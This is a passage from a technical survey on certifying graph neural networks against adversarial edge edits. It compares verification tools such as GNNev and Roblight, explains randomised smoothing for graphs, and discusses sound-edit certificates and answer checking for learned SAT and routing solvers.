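GNNev adds the constraints one layer at a time, starting from the last. At first it lets the inputs to the last layer take any values within precomputed bounds. If no attack exists even then, GNNev certifies the prediction and stops. Otherwise it adds the constraints for the previous layer. This saves work because the last layer involves only the target node and its neighbours, while each earlier layer brings in nodes one step further away.

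The bounds account for the attacker's budget, which is the number of edges they may change. Suppose a node averages its neighbours' values. One neighbour, with a value between 0 and 1, is fixed. The attacker could delete two others, with values from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5, or add two new ones, with values from −3 to 4 and from −2 to 2. Without a budget, the lower bound on the average is $(0-3-2)/3\approx-1.67$. With a budget of one edge, the lower bound rises to $(0+2+3-3)/4=0.5$.

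The table compares the two tools on three-layer networks that sum their messages. The attacker may delete up to ten edges. Each task is to certify, within 300 seconds, the class of one paper in the two citation networks or of a whole graph in the two biochemical collections.

| Data | Tasks | Solved by SCIP-MPNN | Solved by GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2,708 nodes | 2,708 | 2,706 | 2,708 |
| CiteSeer, 3,312 nodes | 3,312 | 3,307 | 3,308 |
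| MUTAG, about 18 nodes per graph | 188 | 70 | 136 |
| ENZYMES, about 33 nodes per graph | 600 | 20 | 210 |

The small biochemical graphs are harder to verify because every node affects the output. The size of a citation network matters less because the verifier needs only the target node's surroundings. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska also tested GNNev on networks of up to 45,954 nodes, but only for sampled nodes with at most 200 others within three steps. When they allowed added edges, they usually offered the attacker just one absent edge per node, because verification quickly gets harder as the number of edges that can change grows.

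Roblight, the tool by Lu, Tan and Benedikt, works like the example with three edges and uses no general solver. It runs the network on the permitted graph closest to the original, which may already be an attack, and then computes bounds. If neither step gives an answer, it branches on an uncertain edge near the target node, trying the edited state first. It also stores intermediate results, so when an edge changes, it recomputes only the affected nodes.

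The next table shows tasks solved and average times for four-layer networks. The citation tasks allow up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions and have a time limit of 300 seconds. The biochemical tasks allow up to 1, 2 or 5 additions or deletions and have a time limit of 600 seconds. Each tool only had to rule out a change to one particular wrong class, because SCIP-MPNN supports nothing stronger.

| Data | Tasks | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
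|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.4 s) | 7,509 (27 s) | 8,912 (54 s) |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.1 s) | 12,193 (15 s) | 12,935 (13 s) |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.1 s) | – | 478 (129 s) |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 (16 s) | – | 672 (114 s) |

The averages include only solved tasks, so they understate Roblight's advantage. GNNev solved fewer tasks than SCIP-MPNN here, although it had been ahead with three layers.

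The two studies also ran SCIP-MPNN with different solvers. GNNev's developers used the version for the commercial solver Gurobi, but Lu, Tan and Benedikt avoided it because it has a bug that can produce false certificates, reporting that no attack exists when one does. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska point out that integer-programming methods can in principle produce a proof that a separate program can check, whereas Roblight cannot.

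Roblight can also find the largest budget that a prediction withstands. For a four-layer network on Cora, deleting a single edge was enough to change the prediction for 580 of the 2,708 papers. Only 17 papers remained undecided after ten minutes each.

The number of cases still grows exponentially. Lu, Tan and Benedikt found that Roblight examined about $2^{0.29(m+1)}$ cases on Cora for $m$ changeable edges, at 0.005 milliseconds each. If this pattern held, verification would take almost an hour for 100 edges and more than two years for 150. They call the scalability of such tools "still extremely limited" and know of none that gives exact results beyond four layers with 32 numbers per node. NeuroSAT runs for 26 rounds, and its updates are more complicated than the layers these tools accept.

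### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A fixed budget around one graph allows only finitely many edited graphs, so a verifier can in principle check them all. When graphs can be of any size, however, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph makes it produce a given output. Their proof translates Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no algorithm solves in general, into a question about such a network.

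Networks that classify single nodes are easier to verify if each node has a limited number of neighbours. A network with $k$ layers uses only information from within $k$ steps of the target node, which one can arrange as a tree around that node. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, the tree has at most ten nodes. The tree can take only finitely many shapes, and for each shape an existing verifier for ordinary neural networks can check all possible node features at once.

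The most useful guarantee for a learned SAT solver would be that it answers correctly on every formula, which is a claim about graphs of unlimited size. The impossibility proof rules out a general verifier for claims of this type. It does not apply directly to literal-clause graphs, because it relies on node features that can store arbitrary whole numbers, while NeuroSAT starts with only two different states.

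### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many randomly edited copies of the input and returns the most common output, without analysing the network itself. If the majority is large enough, a few deliberate edits cannot overturn it. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapts the method to graphs by using separate rates for deleting an existing edge ($p_-$) and adding an absent one ($p_+$).

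Using the same rate to add and delete edges does not work because most possible edges are absent. In the citation network Cora-ML, flipping 1% of all possible edges would add about 28 random edges per node, but the average node has only six. A formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses has about 1,000 literal occurrences and 15,000 absent ones, so the same rate would add about 150 literals and delete about ten.

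The guarantee is easiest to derive when the attack deletes one edge. Let $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.1$. The noise affects all other edges the same way before and after the attack, so only this edge matters.

| | Noisy copies with the edge | Noisy copies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph, which has the edge | 60% | 40% |
| Attacked graph, which does not | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the network outputs "yes" on 90% of the noisy copies of the original. Nobody needs to know which copies these are, because one can assume the worst:

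1. In the worst case, the "yes" outputs fall on copies that become rarer after the attack. These are the copies with the edge, which account for 60 of the 90 percentage points.
2. The other 30 points must come from copies without the edge. They make up three quarters of that group.
3. After the attack, the share of "yes" outputs is therefore at least $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac34=0.775$.
4. This is more than half, so the majority output is still "yes".

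The certificate requires "yes" on more than 77.8% of the original copies. For an attack that adds an edge, the two rows of the table swap places. "Yes" on 90% of the original copies then guarantees "yes" on only 40% of the copies after the attack, and the certificate requires more than 91.7% of the original copies.

For $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions, one groups the noisy copies by the number $q$ of attacked edges on which they differ from the original. Within a group, every copy is more likely to come from the original graph than from the attacked one by the same factor:

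$$\alpha^{\,r_d-q}\,\beta^{\,r_a-q},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1-p_-}{p_+},\quad \beta=\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}$$

In the example, this gives 6 for copies with the edge and 0.44 for copies without it. In the worst case, the "yes" outputs again go to the groups with the highest factors first. There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however large the graph is, so the calculation is fast.

The true share of "yes" outputs is unknown and has to be estimated by sampling. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million noisy copies to compute a lower confidence limit on that share, so each certificate holds with 99% probability. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.

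Setting the two rates separately let the certificates cover many more changes to the words that describe each paper. With both rates at 10%, they covered about two changes on average, compared with 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions with $p_+=1\%$ and $p_-=80\%$. Changes to edges were harder to certify, especially additions, and Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the networks they tested was really robust.

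### Certificates for sound edits only

All these methods limit how many edges change and require the output to stay the same. For formulas, this requirement can be wrong. In one of NeuroSAT's training pairs, deleting one literal and adding its negation reverses the correct answer. A certificate that covered both edits would prove that the network is wrong about one of the two formulas.

A useful certificate must cover only edits that provably preserve the answer. No published work appears to provide one for a learned solver. Geisler and colleagues use such edits to attack and train solvers, but do not certify any outputs.

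The restriction is easy to express. Given a satisfying assignment, one can protect one true literal in each clause and allow changes to all other literal occurrences. For an unsatisfiable formula, one can protect any one literal per clause and permit only deletions. GNNev and Roblight both accept an arbitrary set of changeable edges, so the restriction needs no new theory. The full rule for satisfiable formulas, which protects no particular true literal, adds one condition per clause:

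$$\sum_{i\,\text{true}}\tilde A_{ij}\ge 1\quad\text{for every clause } j$$

Here $\tilde A_{ij}$ is 1 if literal $i$ occurs in clause $j$ after the edit. The constraint is linear, so integer-programming solvers can handle it directly. The main obstacle is scale. With 40 variables and 200 clauses, protecting one literal per clause still leaves 15,800 changeable edges.

Smoothing works on large networks, but its noise can change the correct answer. If each of 200 clauses has five literals and the noise deletes 40% of the literals, about two clauses lose all of theirs. An empty clause is false, so a perfect solver would answer "unsatisfiable" on most noisy copies of a satisfiable formula.

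Discarding the noisy copies that the known assignment no longer satisfies can invalidate the guarantee. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) study this problem for inputs with Gaussian noise in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Suppose a filter discards nine of ten noisy copies, and 90% of the rest get the same label. The standard calculation applies to the share of all copies that are kept and given this label, which is 9%. Using 90% instead can give a false certificate, because an edit also changes how many copies the filter keeps. In one of their examples, the incorrect calculation certifies a distance of 0.19 although the output changes at 0.10. They also found such errors in a published system that filters out low-confidence predictions.

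Khilji and colleagues prove that using the joint share is always valid for a fixed filter, but the guarantee is smaller if few copies survive. For example, if each of 200 clauses has two true literals and the noise deletes a tenth of all literals, the assignment still satisfies only about 13% of the copies, not counting those satisfied only because of added literals.

If the noise, like the attacker, had to leave one true literal in each clause unchanged, every noisy copy would stay satisfiable and the filter would be unnecessary. But choosing those literals requires a satisfying assignment, and anyone who has one no longer needs the solver. Researchers could therefore use such certificates to test a solver on formulas with known answers, but not to confirm its answer to a new formula.

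### Checking the answer

For many combinatorial problems, a program can check the answer without analysing the network. If a solver outputs a truth assignment, the check takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A wrong assignment fails the check regardless of what caused the error, including an unanticipated attack.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a proof. Many classical solvers can record the clauses they derive, and a separate program checks each one. For example, the clauses $(v_1\lor v_2)$ and $(v_1\lor\neg v_2)$ give the resolvent $(v_1)$, which together with $(\neg v_1)$ gives the empty clause. These two steps prove that any formula containing the three original clauses is unsatisfiable. But proofs can be far longer than the formula. In 2016, a proof for a problem about Pythagorean triples took up 200 terabytes. NeuroSAT produces no proof, so without help from another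 solver, its answer of "unsatisfiable" means only that it found no solution.

If NeuroSAT also had to give an assignment whenever it answers "satisfiable", the attack could no longer cause wrong answers. But it would still make the network miss solutions, which checking assignments cannot recover.

One can check a tour by comparing its length with a lower bound. Every tour has two links at each city, so a simple bound is half the sum of the two shortest links at every city. No tour can be shorter than this. For four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the bound is 4, which proves that the tour along the sides is optimal. With a fifth city at the centre, the bound is 4.121 and the best tour has length 4.414. The check then proves only that this tour is at most 7.1% longer than the optimum, although it is optimal.

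Better bounds take more computation, and a network can help find them. *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) trains a network to do this. It separates structural error, which arises when the chosen type of certificate cannot represent the optimum, from error caused by imperfect predictions, which training can reduce.

Other tasks have no comparable check. When a network labels a gate in a circuit, for example as an "adder", the label has no witness that could be used to verify it, so certifying the network itself matters more.

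If a learned solver's answers can be checked, a classical solver can take over whenever one fails. An attack then increases the solving time but doesn't cause wrong answers. Suppose the learned solver takes one second, the classical one takes ten, and all formulas are satisfiable. If the learned solver finds a valid assignment for 70% of them, the average time is four seconds. If an attack lowers this to 20%, the average rises to nine seconds. If the learned solver always fails, the average is eleven seconds, one more than with the classical solver alone.

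This calculation assumes that the edits do not slow down the classical solver. With a strict time limit, even an exact solver can return a worse solution after an attack, as Gurobi did in the ROCO experiments by Lu, Li and colleagues.
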